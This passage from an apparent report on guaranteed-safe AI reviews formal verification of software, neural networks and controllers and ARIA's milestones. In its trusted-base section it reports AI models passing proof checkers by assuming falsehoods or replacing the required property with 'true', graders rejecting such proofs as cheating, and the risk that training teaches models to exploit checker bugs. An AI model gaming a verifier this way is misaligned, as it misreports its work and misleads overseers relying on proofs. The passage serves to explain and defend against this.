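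D scores 1. Its guardrail can consider several readings of "harm" at once, which is better than relying on one, but no one has shown that an acceptable reading is among them. It scores above 0 because, for a limited job such as checking software patches, an operator could replace "harm" with a list of measurable failures.

E scores 0. For the climate agent, Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem, which are general descriptions of what people want. The formal definitions of harm don't raise the score to 1 because they need a default for every person affected, and nobody has agreed on one for changes to the whole planet's climate.

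## How mature are the proof methods?

Even with a good world model and specification, someone still has to prove that the system meets the specification. In the error budget, this part of the risk is ε, the chance of a violation inside a valid model. The difficulty of the proof varies with the kind of system, and a single score for "formal methods" would hide these differences. Companies already rely on proofs about software and chips. Proofs about neural networks work for fairly simple properties, and proofs about learned controllers in random physical environments have rarely been used outside research.

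### Verified software and hardware before AI

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel (an operating-system core that keeps other programs apart). In 2009, its developers completed the main proof, which shows that the kernel's C code never does anything its abstract specification rules out.

Published figures for the effort of verifying seL4 differ. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, while Ammann gives about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines. The 20 person-years cover the 2009 proof, with about 11 spent on seL4 itself and about 9 on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Ammann gives no breakdown, but her higher figure probably includes later proofs and perhaps the time spent writing the kernel. The extra 600 lines are assembly code, which the 2009 proof assumed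 to be correct.

Even at 20 person-years, the team verified only about two lines of C per person per working day. The developers expected a second, similar kernel to take about six person-years, because most of the tools would already exist.

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source program. It took about 100,000 lines of proof and six person-years, according to Ammann. The effort seems to have been worthwhile. Around 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. In about six years of computing time, they found no wrong translations by the verified part of CompCert, though they did find errors in unverified parts.

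DARPA's HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017, tested whether proofs also stop attackers. Its teams built verified flight-control software that expert red teams could not break (Ammann, 2026, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*). The vehicles included a small quadcopter and a full-size helicopter, and seL4 was among the verified components. In the helicopter test, the attackers started with control of the part of the onboard computer that handled a camera, but could not reach the flight controls. This is a more realistic test than attacking from outside, because it assumes that something unverified has already failed.

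HACMS is the best evidence that proofs can protect a real vehicle, but the teams verified only the most critical components. The tools of the time could not prove the security of the whole system. A red team with a few weeks may also miss an attack that a government could find in a year.

Chip makers have used formal methods routinely for longer than most software companies have, partly because they can't easily patch a circuit after selling it. In 1994 Intel set aside $475 million to deal with Pentium processors that sometimes divided wrongly, and proofs about arithmetic circuits have since become a normal part of chip design. These proofs usually cover individual blocks, such as the divider, rather than the whole processor.

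### What AI has changed

Vericoding means giving an AI model a formal specification and asking for a program and a machine-checked proof that the program meets it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny and Verus pass most of the logical work to automatic solvers, so the model mainly has to supply hints. In Lean, the model has to write more of the proof.

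| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

ARIA and others usually quote the right-hand column, but someone using a single model would have got the results in the middle column. Bursuc and colleagues calculated the percentages from about 6,900 tasks, after removing faulty ones and setting aside a large group of Lean tasks with weaker specifications, which they reported separately. Each model normally had five attempts at a task, and most solutions need fewer than 100 lines. When the researchers inspected a sample of successes, about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations, so some of the proofs established less than they appeared to.

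Progress was already quick then. On an older set of Dafny tasks, where the program is given and only the proof hints are missing, the best result rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent about a year later. But arithmetic on very large numbers, which much cryptography needs, remained difficult. The nine models together solved 48 per cent of those tasks in Dafny and 5 per cent in Verus.

Tests on single functions are getting too easy. ScienceToStartup summarises an experiment in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8 per cent of the problems in CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean tasks. Researchers have therefore moved on to tests on whole repositories, where many files have to work together.

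In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) built 43 such repositories from real projects, with 2,705 specifications in total. An agent has 90 minutes per repository to write the missing code and prove every specification. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, completed 27 of the 43. On ten repositories, no agent succeeded, even when it was given the code and only had to write the proofs.

The same agent proved 87.3 per cent of the individual specifications. Its failures clustered, so it completed far more repositories than it would have if each specification had an independent 87.3 per cent chance of success. In that case, it would complete an average repository, which has 63 specifications, about once in 5,000 tries. In nine of its 16 unfinished repositories, more than ten specifications remained unproved, and these often depended on the same few missing facts about the program.

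Those missing facts are usually invariants, statements that stay true whatever the program does, such as "no two accounts share a number". People who verify large systems build libraries of reusable intermediate results about invariants. The successful agents did this too, but the others tended to work on each specification separately. The other agents succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts at specifications that needed no intermediate results, but in only 51 per cent of attempts at those that needed a chain of four or more.

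In five cases, freedom to write the code helped an agent avoid a complicated algorithm. The agent wrote a simpler one that met the same specifications but ran less efficiently. This is a problem only if speed matters, in which case the specification should have included a speed requirement.

Vero leaves out concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once, because existing proofs about them were hard to translate into Lean. Such programs matter a great deal for operating systems and networks. But a proof published in 2026 covers the compiled kernel of xv6, a small teaching operating system, on eight processor cores with interrupts and disk traffic. Verifying concurrent code is therefore feasible for a small kernel, though a commercial kernel has thousands of times as much code.

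With more time than Vero allows, AI has completed much larger proofs. *lf-lean*, from the formal-methods company Theorem, describes a translation of all 1,276 statements in a textbook on logic and programming, with proofs that the translations are faithful. AI handled 97 per cent without help. People spent about two days on six very hard statements, and AI then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that people would have needed about 2.75 person-years for the whole job. The comparison slightly favours AI, because the company made the estimate itself and the original text supplies a ready-made specification for each translation.

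Recent work in mathematics gives a better idea of how large machine-checked proofs can now be. Anthropic reports that Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in under two weeks. In 2024, mathematicians had started a multi-year community effort to do the same. Claude's proof has about 13 million lines, some 65 times as many as the original seL4 proof. Length is evidently less of an obstacle than it was, at least when everybody agrees on what the theorem should be.

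### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem turned to software that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests important code by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. In each test, a small program called the entry point passes the input to some of the library's functions.

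Claude turned these tests into theorems. For each of 239 entry points, it proved a statement of this form:

for every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally

Exiting normally means no crash, no memory error and no failed assertion (a check that the programmer put in the code). There are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of that size, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply when the program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with all its libraries built in and a fixed amount of memory, on top of a mathematical model of Linux. The kernel of Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked the proofs.

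Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof in a few weeks, Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

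The theorems cover less than the phrase "123 verified libraries" suggests. They guarantee only that a library doesn't crash, so it could still return the wrong answer. They cover only the functions that the test programs call, and only when called in the same way. They also apply to one RISC-V build, whereas a phone or laptop usually runs a different build on a different processor. A libexpat user gets the bug fix but, strictly speaking, not the guarantee. Comparing this work with seL4 is also unfair, because seL4's developers proved that the kernel does what it should, which is much harder than proving that it doesn't crash.

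The result is still remarkable because Claude worked on ordinary software as it stood, without rewriting it in a special language. Critics had objected that such software is too big and messy for proof. Claude failed on some targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those so that others can try.

OpenNET also reports proofs of correctness. One shows that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for the format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matches a formal description of how Python behaves. Python has no official formal description, so the team compared the new interpreter with the standard one on more than 1.7 million random programs. They agreed 99.95 per cent of the time, and the disagreements, up to about 850, were all known edge cases. The interpreter proof therefore still depends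 on testing, because only testing could show that the formal description was right.

Many AI-written proofs concern a model of a program instead of the program itself. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked Claude to formalise one of Anthropic's software kits. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus call this excellent bug-finding, but they point out that it doesn't show the code is correct, because a proof about a model covers only that model. They think the bottleneck has moved from proving to modelling and specification. They work for a company that sells help with both, but the 123-library project supports their view. That project went so fast largely because its specification could be taken from existing tests.

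### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is also a short program, but its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers that no programmer chose. Verifiers deal with this through bound propagation, which calculates bounds on the output, layer by layer, for a range of inputs at once.

A network with two neurons is enough to show how it works. ReLU(z) means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, which is what a common type of artificial neuron computes. Let the network be

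f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

and suppose its output must never exceed 0.6 for any x between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5, but a verifier doesn't know that.

The simplest method tracks the range of each neuron. Both neurons output values between 0 and 1, so f is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is true but too weak, because it combines the highest value of one neuron with the lowest value of the other, and no single x gives both.

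A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on x, using straight lines as limits. On this range ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(2x − 1) is never below 0 or below 2x − 1. Therefore

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(0, 2x − 1)

The right-hand side peaks at 0.75, when x = 0.5. This is closer but still above 0.6.

The verifier now splits the problem in two, which is the "branch" in branch-and-bound. If x is negative, both neurons give 0, so f is 0. If x is positive, ReLU(x) is exactly x, and the limit becomes x − max(0, 2x − 1), which never exceeds 0.5. Both halves pass, so the property holds for every x in the range. If either half had failed, the verifier would have kept splitting it until it found a proof or a counterexample, or ran out of time.

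Each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases to check, so 300 undecided neurons could mean 2^300 cases. Good verifiers avoid most of these by splitting only where the bounds are too loose, and they run many cases in parallel on graphics processors. But the worst-case running time is still exponential, and nobody expects an algorithm that is fast for every network.

Researchers have compared verifiers since 2020 in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Its smaller benchmarks include ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. One property requires the network's score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when another aircraft is far away and much slower. The larger benchmarks have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, for which the property is that small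 changes to an image's pixels don't change the label.

The size of VGG-16 makes the methods look more powerful than they are. A tiny change to an image leaves most neurons clearly on or off, so few need to be split into separate cases. Proofs that allow larger image changes can be harder even for a much smaller network. Each proof also covers only one image and the allowed changes to it, so a new image needs a new proof.

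A frontier language model is probably thousands of times larger than VGG-16, but other obstacles to verifying it may be harder than size. Small pixel changes define a natural neighbourhood around an image. Text has nothing quite like this, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a prompt. There are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 word pieces, given a vocabulary of 100,000. The verifier would also need a formula for the property being checked, and nobody has a formula for "harmless answer". It would then have to follow the model through hundreds of steps, because each word the model writes becomes part of its next input.

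Cryptographers can prove a more modest claim about large models, namely which one answered a prompt. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's FlashProve lets a client verify this at 70 to 95 times the usual cost. Such a proof could help with proposal C, in which hardware has to establish what it is running, but it doesn't limit what the model may answer.

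Most guaranteed-safe proposals avoid verifying the large model itself by checking only what it produces, such as a program, a plan or a much smaller controller.

### Proofs about learned controllers

The random walk's certificate was a score that does not grow on average, and it took one line to check because every position had the same odds. In a physical system, the odds and forces vary from state to state, and a neural network may choose the actions. Ammann wants to train neural networks as certificates. Some of these are supermartingales, like the random walk's score. Others are barrier functions, which separate safe states from dangerous ones, or Lyapunov functions, which, like energy, keep falling until the system settles.

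The choice of certificate makes an enormous difference. Take a controller that halves an error x at every step while random noise disturbs it:

next x = x/2 + noise

The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1, the error starts at 0, and danger begins when x reaches 1 in either direction. A natural score is V = x². Its average after one step is x²/4 + 0.01, so it grows by at most 0.01 per step. If a score is never negative and grows by at most c per step on average, the chance that it reaches a level L within N steps is at most

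(starting score + cN) / L

For V = x² this gives 0.01N. The bound is 10 per cent after 10 steps and worthless after 100.

Another possible certificate is V = e^(25x²). It starts at 1 and grows by at most 0.42 per step on average, but the danger level is now e^25, or about 72 billion. After a million steps, the bound is still below 6 in a million. Only the certificate has changed, not the controller or the noise. Someone who knows probability well could find this certificate by hand, but for several interacting variables and a neural controller, it makes sense to let a machine search.

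The search is usually a loop. One program trains a network to act as the certificate, and another, the verifier, looks for states where the certificate breaks the rules. Each failure becomes a new training example, and the loop ends when the verifier shows that no failures remain. Ammann wants future tools to store failures alongside the models, so that AI agents can reuse them.

The final check is the expensive part, since it has to cover every state and not just a sample. Suppose every state lies within a distance h of some point that the verifier checks, and the quantity it checks can change by at most K per unit of distance. If the certificate passes at each of those points with a margin of at least Kh, it passes everywhere. But the number of points grows very quickly with the number of variables. This is the cost at 100 points per variable and a million checks per second:

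| State variables | Points to check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 6 | 10^12 | 12 days |
| 10 | 10^20 | 3 million years |

Bound propagation does better than a plain grid because it can handle large, easy regions in one step and split only the difficult ones. Still, most demonstrations published up to 2025 had between two and about six state variables, and those with random noise tended to be at the lower end. An inverted pendulum has two, its angle and its speed, and a drone flying in a vertical plane has six, while a detailed model of a national power grid has thousands.

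Engineers can work around this by reducing a grid to a few variables, such as its frequency and total supply, and proving something about the reduced model. This makes the proof easier but the model less faithful, so the risk moves from ε to δ. They can also divide a task into stages and certify each separately. Nine stages that each succeed with probability 0.999 give about 0.991 overall, as long as each stage ends in a state where the next certificate applies. This approach suits physical systems with loosely connected parts. Grids are harder because a fault in one region can spread to another within seconds.

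AI will probably help less here than it has with software. A better model can find a cleverer certificate. It can also find a neater way to divide a system, which might matter a lot. But it can't reduce the number of states. A language model that writes a million-line proof still needs a mathematical reason why the controller is safe, and for some learned controllers there may be no short one.

### The trusted base

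Even when one of these proofs is valid, the system can fail if something in the trusted base is wrong, and the proof checker is only one part of that base. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small checker will reject any invalid proof. That is broadly right, and it is why Claude could write 180 million lines that nobody will ever read.

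AI models sometimes pass the proof checker without proving the required property. Bursuc and colleagues checked for models that told the checker to assume something false, from which anything can be proved, or replaced the required property with "true". In Vero, the grader rejected 14 per cent of the strongest agent's unproved specifications as cheating. In *Updates*, gasstationmanager (2026) warns that mathematicians new to Lean may not realise that a proof can compile and still mislead. The post recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and using SafeVerify and Comparator to check the proof against them.

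The checker may also have a bug that makes it accept a false theorem. This used to be a minor worry, because a person had to stumble on the bug and then fail to notice the absurd result. An AI system that tries millions of proof steps is more likely to find it, and training that rewards accepted proofs could teach the system to exploit it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind. An easy defence is to run the proof through a second, independently written checker, as Anthropic did for Fermat's Last Theorem.

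A verified program can still be exposed to bugs in the code that runs underneath it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs use when they run. The theorem about zlib was still true, but it didn't cover the runtime, where a security hole can be just as useful to an attacker.

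Proving properties of compiled code, as in the 123-library project, removes the compiler and the programming language from the trusted base. Keles approves but thinks the remaining trusted base is still huge, since it includes models of the processor and Linux. Ammann adds that the official description of a processor's instructions is often hundreds of pages of prose, with ambiguities that people notice only when two chips behave differently. Processors also leak information in ways that no description of their instructions covers. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, read secrets from the traces a processor leaves when it runs instructions early that the program may turn out not to need.

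Many neural network verifiers are based on exact arithmetic, but real networks run on rounded numbers. A network that passes verification by a very small margin can therefore fail in use. Requiring a larger margin usually solves this.

Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties of which program they have proved. He argues that anyone can check a bug report, whereas a claim of verification depends on definitions and models that few people will read. He is right about the wording, and right that every such claim should list what the proof assumes.

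Many such lists include the assumption that nobody can break the encryption. Common schemes rely on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that cryptographers believe are hard but have not proved to be. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of these problems, so the United States has adopted newer standards designed to withstand such attacks.

For example, the proof that only authorised devices can reach a network assumes that nobody can forge a device's identity. If the signature scheme turns out to be weak, the proof is still valid, but an attacker may be able to get into the network. Developers can then switch to another scheme and rerun the proof, which is fairly easy if they kept the assumption separate from the rest of the proof.

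Shared assumptions also make failures less likely but more widespread. Suppose 100 verified components each depend on a different assumption with a 0.1 per cent chance of being false. The chance that at least one component fails is then roughly 10 per cent, but the chance that they all fail is practically zero. If all 100 depend on the same assumption, the chance of any failure falls to 0.1 per cent, but all 100 would fail together. Widespread use of verified software would probably move the world towards the second case, since everyone would sensibly reuse the same few proof checkers, processor models and encryption schemes.

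### Scores for the five proposals

| Proposal | Score for proof methods |
|---|---|
| A. Verified software and hardware | 3 |
| B. Gatekeeper for one physical system | 2 |
| C. Provably compliant hardware and software | 2 |
| D. Learned model that bounds harm | 1 |
| E. General agent in the open world | 1 |

Proposal A scores 3, close to a 4. People already depend on verified components, including encryption code in the Firefox browser, and AI has removed much of the cost that kept such components rare. The proposal falls short of a 4 because it also promises verified replacements for large, ageing systems. Nobody yet relies on proofs of correctness for systems that large, and no agent succeeded on the hardest Vero repositories.

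B fits the anchor for a 2 almost exactly because its certificates work in the laboratory on systems much smaller than a grid. Its score could rise quickly if a few well-chosen variables turn out to be enough for a useful guarantee.

C would score 3 for its software alone, but its hardware has to resist people who can open the case and tamper with the chip, and proofs against that kind of attack are much less developed. The plan to rewrite neural networks as verified code has worked only for small examples.

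D scores 1. Its method works in the toy experiment, but no current method can prove a bound on the error in a large neural network's estimates of the theories' weights after finite training.

E also scores 1, compared with 0 for modelling and 0 for stating safety. Existing methods can prove that an agent's plan obeys a precise rule in a small artificial world, but they are far from doing this for a world model that includes a climate.

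## How fast is the feedback, and can the milestones be tested?

A team building a safety guarantee discovers mistakes in its proof, specification and world model at very different speeds. A proof checker can reject a bad proof within seconds. An attacker may take weeks to discover that the software around a verified program doesn't behave as its developers assumed. A false belief about how a power grid behaves in an extreme storm can go unnoticed until such a storm occurs.

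### Three feedback loops

| Source of feedback | Errors it can expose | Typical wait | Rounds in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Gaps in the proof | Seconds to hours | Thousands |
| Attack on a built system | False assumptions about the surrounding software, some gaps in the specification | Weeks | About six |
| Real operation | False beliefs about a physical or social system | Years, or never for rare disasters | Often less than one |

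These waits are rough estimates, but they differ so much that better figures would hardly change the picture.

An AI agent whose proof takes a minute to check can make 1,440 attempts a day, compared with 24 if each check takes an hour. To speed this up, Ammann wants many agents to work in parallel, each on its own copy of the proof, with the checker running close to the AI model. Adding a fact to a large collection of proofs shouldn't mean rechecking all of it. Under ARIA's 2024 plan, a failed check should also return a counterexample or a helpful error message. The checker's verdicts are reliable, take little compute and don't need a person, which probably helps explain why AI has become good at proofs so quickly.

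Attacking a verified system tests the assumptions behind its proof. Of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems, 11 were in unverified code around the program, where a proof checker would not have found them. But a system has to be built before it can be attacked, and few people can break verified software.

Real operation gives plenty of feedback about ordinary conditions. If a grid model predicts the frequency every second, engineers can make 86,400 comparisons a day, and they will reject a badly wrong model within a week. But one second is much like the next, so the comparisons are weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests, and hardly any come from emergencies. Models of people get even less feedback. For example, a model of how a city responds to a lockdown can be properly tested only during a lockdown.

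AI speeds up proof checking and attacks far more than it speeds up real-world tests that depend on waiting for events such as storms. In the error budget, a programme could therefore cut ε, the chance of a violation inside a valid model, by a factor of a thousand while barely reducing δ, the chance that reality leaves the model. If the team measures its progress in completed proofs, it will appear to be making rapid progress even though δ has barely changed.

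### Three million trials without an accident

How long would it take to confirm from experience that a harm is rare? The 3/n rule that limited δ earlier works for any failure rate. If p is the chance of harm in one trial, the chance of getting through n independent trials without harm is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the number of trials needed for 95 per cent confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

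n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a claimed failure rate of one in a million, the exact number is 2,995,731, or about 3 million trials. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million.

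Suppose a trial is one day of running a power grid or a similar site:

| Claimed chance of failure per day | Failure-free days needed | Wait with one site | Wait with 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 years | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 82 years | 30 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 8,200 years | 8 years |

One operator would need 82 years to confirm the earlier grid specification, which allowed the frequency to leave its band on one day in 10,000. Collecting data from many sites shortens this greatly, which favours software that runs on millions of identical machines. The gain is smaller if the sites can fail together, because a thousand controllers that share a flaw and meet the same heatwave provide evidence closer to that of one trial than of a thousand.

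Engineers can save time by testing only the dangerous conditions if they can create those conditions on a test rig or a computer. Suppose the controller fails only in severe storms, which come on one day in 1,000, and the claim is that it fails in at most one storm in 1,000. Then 3,000 storms are enough to test the claim, but waiting for them to occur naturally would take 3 million days. A simulator can produce them in an afternoon, but they are only as realistic as the world model, whose accuracy is in doubt.

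Backup controllers are another way to reduce the testing needed. If the main controller fails once in 1,000 trials and the backup fails once in 1,000 of the times it has to take over, the two fail together once in a million trials. Testing each figure takes about 3,000 trials. But the backup has to be tested during real failures of the main controller, or realistic imitations of them. A backup that works under normal conditions may still fail when it has to take over, because it may rely on the same broken sensor as the main controller.

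For the worst harms, no number of sites would be enough, because there is only one climate and an AI system that escapes human control might do so only once. Counting occurrences cannot support a claim that such an event has a one-in-a-million chance, so the claim has to rest on the model and on arguments that the model is right.

### ARIA's 2024 targets

Because the most important errors show up so late, a programme needs earlier milestones that show whether it is on course. A useful check on a milestone is whether two people who disagree about the programme could bet on it and later agree on who won.

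In ARIA's 2024 plan, Dalrymple set three targets, each a demonstration that would refute one claim made by sceptics. The claims were that nobody could formally specify safety in the real world, that AI which provably met such a specification wouldn't be competitive, and that nobody would use it even if it were. This design is better than that of most research plans because Dalrymple stated in advance what critics would have to concede if the targets were met. Theorists were responsible for the fourth target, defining the modelling languages.

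**A tool for domain experts.** People who know power grids or epidemics but are not mathematicians should be able to write and improve models and specifications of their own systems, and models from different fields should connect. An outsider could test this by giving the tool to 20 grid engineers, asking them to model a system its developers had never seen, and having other experts look for mistakes. The plan instead proposed judging the interface by reviews from users across the programme, who are likely to be more patient with it than a busy engineer. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, ARIA planned to spend £14.2m on teams for the interface and the software behind it. The projects run for 27 or 30 months, with a real checkpoint after 12 months, when ARIA itself decides whether to continue. A bet on this target would need a pass mark, such as how many of the 20 engineers must succeed.

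One target required a neural controller for a complex and important system, with proved bounds on risk. In simulation, it had to perform better than controllers without such bounds and cope better with adverse events. Dalrymple wanted the teams working on applications to set the benchmarks, so the controller's builders would not choose their own test. He also looked for problems that come in a range of sizes, from almost trivial, through sizes that existing methods handle routinely, to one that would be "a game-changer". For a power grid, the sizes might run from one generator to a whole country, and anyone could see how large a problem a team had solved.

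The plan had two weaknesses. A controller could pass in simulation even if the simulation was wrong, so the target didn't test the simulation's accuracy, which is the hardest part of proposal B (the gatekeeper for one physical system). The work was also to be secret by default, because the same methods could help people misuse AI. An outsider can't check a controller's certificate without having the controller or a cryptographic proof that the certificate belongs to it. Ammann lists this problem among those that still need work.

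ARIA offered a single £18m grant to host all of this research, with applications due by 1 October 2025, but then cancelled it because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. As a result, nobody found out whether the target was achievable. A good bet on the controller would have specified in advance whether a cancelled target counts as a missed one.

The last of the three demonstrations would be a production deployment, with an organisation maintaining a working system in real use. This is the easiest target for an outsider to judge, because it depends only on whether the organisation runs the system. But a planning tool whose advice the staff ignore could count as a deployment, and so could a system with a very weak guarantee. Requiring the operator to rely on the proved bound for, say, six months would make the target much harder to meet with systems like these.

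*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), from the University of Oxford, describes nine teams that began work towards this target. ARIA has since dropped the second phase, which would have funded physical applications, though the first-phase projects can finish. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes involved and is now working with industrial partners. That is sensible preparation, but ARIA doesn't report a system in production. When it recruited these teams, ARIA told applicants that the programme's success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper worked in a safety-critical domain, and the programme hasn't met that test yet.

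ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the theory teams' intended output as a single dissertation-length document that defines the languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates. Anyone can check whether this document exists. In May 2026, Ammann still described it as a goal of the programme. By September, at least seven of the theory projects had closed and at least eleven were still active.

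It is harder to judge whether the definition is good. The 2024 plan proposed to evaluate the theorists mainly by how much they built on each other's work, and partly by subjective review. But mathematicians can build on each other's work for years without helping engineers. A better test would use the plan's appendix, which lists the notations that the new language should unify, including differential equations, Markov processes and Petri nets. An outsider could translate a published model from each notation into the new language and check whether it still gives the same predictions.

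In the 2026 plan, success in the narrow sense means producing "credible proof points" on consequential systems, along with the tools that make them possible. This is vaguer than any of the 2024 targets, because two people could easily disagree about whether a proof point is credible or a system is consequential.

### Fifteen years and five per cent

Dalrymple based the targets on the argument that rival powers could agree to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees if two conditions held. The safe path would have to take less than 15 years and, along the way, yield more than 5 per cent of the value that unconstrained AI could produce.

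The argument uses a game in which two players each choose between safe designs and mainstream AI, which has a higher chance of a catastrophic accident. If the safe path takes too long or earns too little, neither player wants to take it. If it is quick and profitable enough, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the other does too. In the 2024 plan, people currently expect the safe path to take 30 years and yield 3 per cent, which is too slow and unprofitable for either player to want it. After a successful programme, they would expect it to take 13 years and yield 6 per cent, which is enough to make the game a stag hunt.

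The mathematics is short. Let T be the length of the safe path in years, and s the share of AI's value that players still get during that time. Money discounts at 5.33 per cent a year, so the part of all future value that arrives after year T is

w = 1.0533^(−T)

and the share of the full value that the safe path keeps is

w + s(1 − w)

The plan assumes that a successful programme would actually achieve a yield of 16.9 per cent, although its chart puts the yield at 20 per cent. With 10 years and a yield of 16.9 per cent, the safe path keeps 66 per cent. At the limits of 15 years and 5 per cent, it keeps about 49 per cent.

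The two conditions in the formula differ in importance. On a 15-year path, doubling the yield from 5 to 10 per cent adds less than 3 percentage points to the value kept, while finishing just one year sooner adds more than 2. The discount rate matters more than either. At 1 per cent a year, which Dalrymple uses elsewhere for the distant future, the same path keeps 87 per cent of the value. So a slow, safe path may appeal more to a government that cares about future generations than to one worried about the next election.

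The claim is close to untestable as a milestone. Its fifteen-year period runs from 2024 to 2039, and nobody will ever observe how much unconstrained AI would have earned in a world that constrained it. The figures for how people perceive the safe path are illustrative and don't come from a survey. Surveying officials and AI researchers before and after the programme could have tested the part of the claim that ARIA hoped to influence. Instead, we have Ammann's judgement in May 2026 that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely.

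### Eight weeks to build, break and think again

The cybersecurity contest that ARIA opened in 2026 has much shorter feedback loops. Ammann's call for proposals divides the work into eight-week cycles. A blue team, typically two to four people with up to £200,000 of computing, spends six weeks building a component and proving that it meets a stated specification under a stated threat model. A red team then attacks it for a week. In the last week, the blue team studies the results and chooses its next target with ARIA. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann explains that short cycles let teams keep adjusting their goals to what AI can do, which would not be possible under a three-year plan.

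Several rules make the results easier to trust:

- No organisation can be on both the blue side and the red side.
- The red team can watch the blue teams' work throughout the six weeks of building.
- For each successful attack, it has to hand over material that lets others reproduce the attack.
- The blue teams must publish all their specifications and proofs.

Publication matters most for outsiders, because anyone with a proof checker can then confirm the mathematical part without asking ARIA.

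One example target is SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. An attacker can send the server any bytes without logging in. At minimum, the team would verify how the server reads incoming packets, sets up the connection and checks who is logging in. A more ambitious version would add the part that runs several sessions over one connection, and the final goal is a complete replacement that works with existing SSH programs. Two people could easily bet on any of these steps, because it would be clear whether the new server's proof passed the checker and whether the server worked with existing programs.

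The contest as a whole has no such pass mark. ARIA will judge each project on many things, including the realism of the threat model, performance under attack and the credibility of the path to adoption. Teams also choose a new target every eight weeks, so one that misses an ambitious goal can quietly move to an easier one. The HHMI results suggest that tolerating such failures is a good idea, so the remedy is a public record of what each team set out to do. Outsiders can keep that record if the teams publish each specification before the attack week.

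One week is also a fairly short time for the attack. In the call, ARIA expected the red team to handle three to five blue teams at once, but it has since backed eight cybersecurity projects with £22m. If the red team has to attack all eight in the same week, each will get less attention than planned, although AI tools may make up for this.

Even if no attack succeeded, a lot of doubt would remain. At most eight cycles fit between the start on 1 September 2026 and the end of November 2027, and breaks around workshops will probably reduce that to seven. If eight teams' systems each survived seven attacks, then by the rule of three the 56 results would show only that a week's attack would break fewer than about 5 per cent of such systems. Even that assumes the attacks are independent trials of similar systems, which they aren't. Most of the confidence will therefore have to come from the proofs.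 A successful attack would teach us more than a dozen failed ones, because the attacks are meant to find false assumptions.

Teams that started on time finished their first cycle in late October and by early December were about to finish building for the second. ARIA's programme page describes projects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices, but gives no results from the attacks. The first formal milestone comes after three cycles, which would be February 2027.

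Adoption will take longer to judge. Ammann's call describes it as the programme's ultimate test of success and gives teams 12 months after their project ends to take steps towards deployment or commercialisation. If they don't, ARIA may reassign the commercial rights or require them to release the work openly. For projects that finish in November 2027, the deadline is November 2028. This is a good milestone because it has a date and outsiders can see whether anybody is using the product.

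### LawZero's aim, and the challenges in *Provably safe systems*

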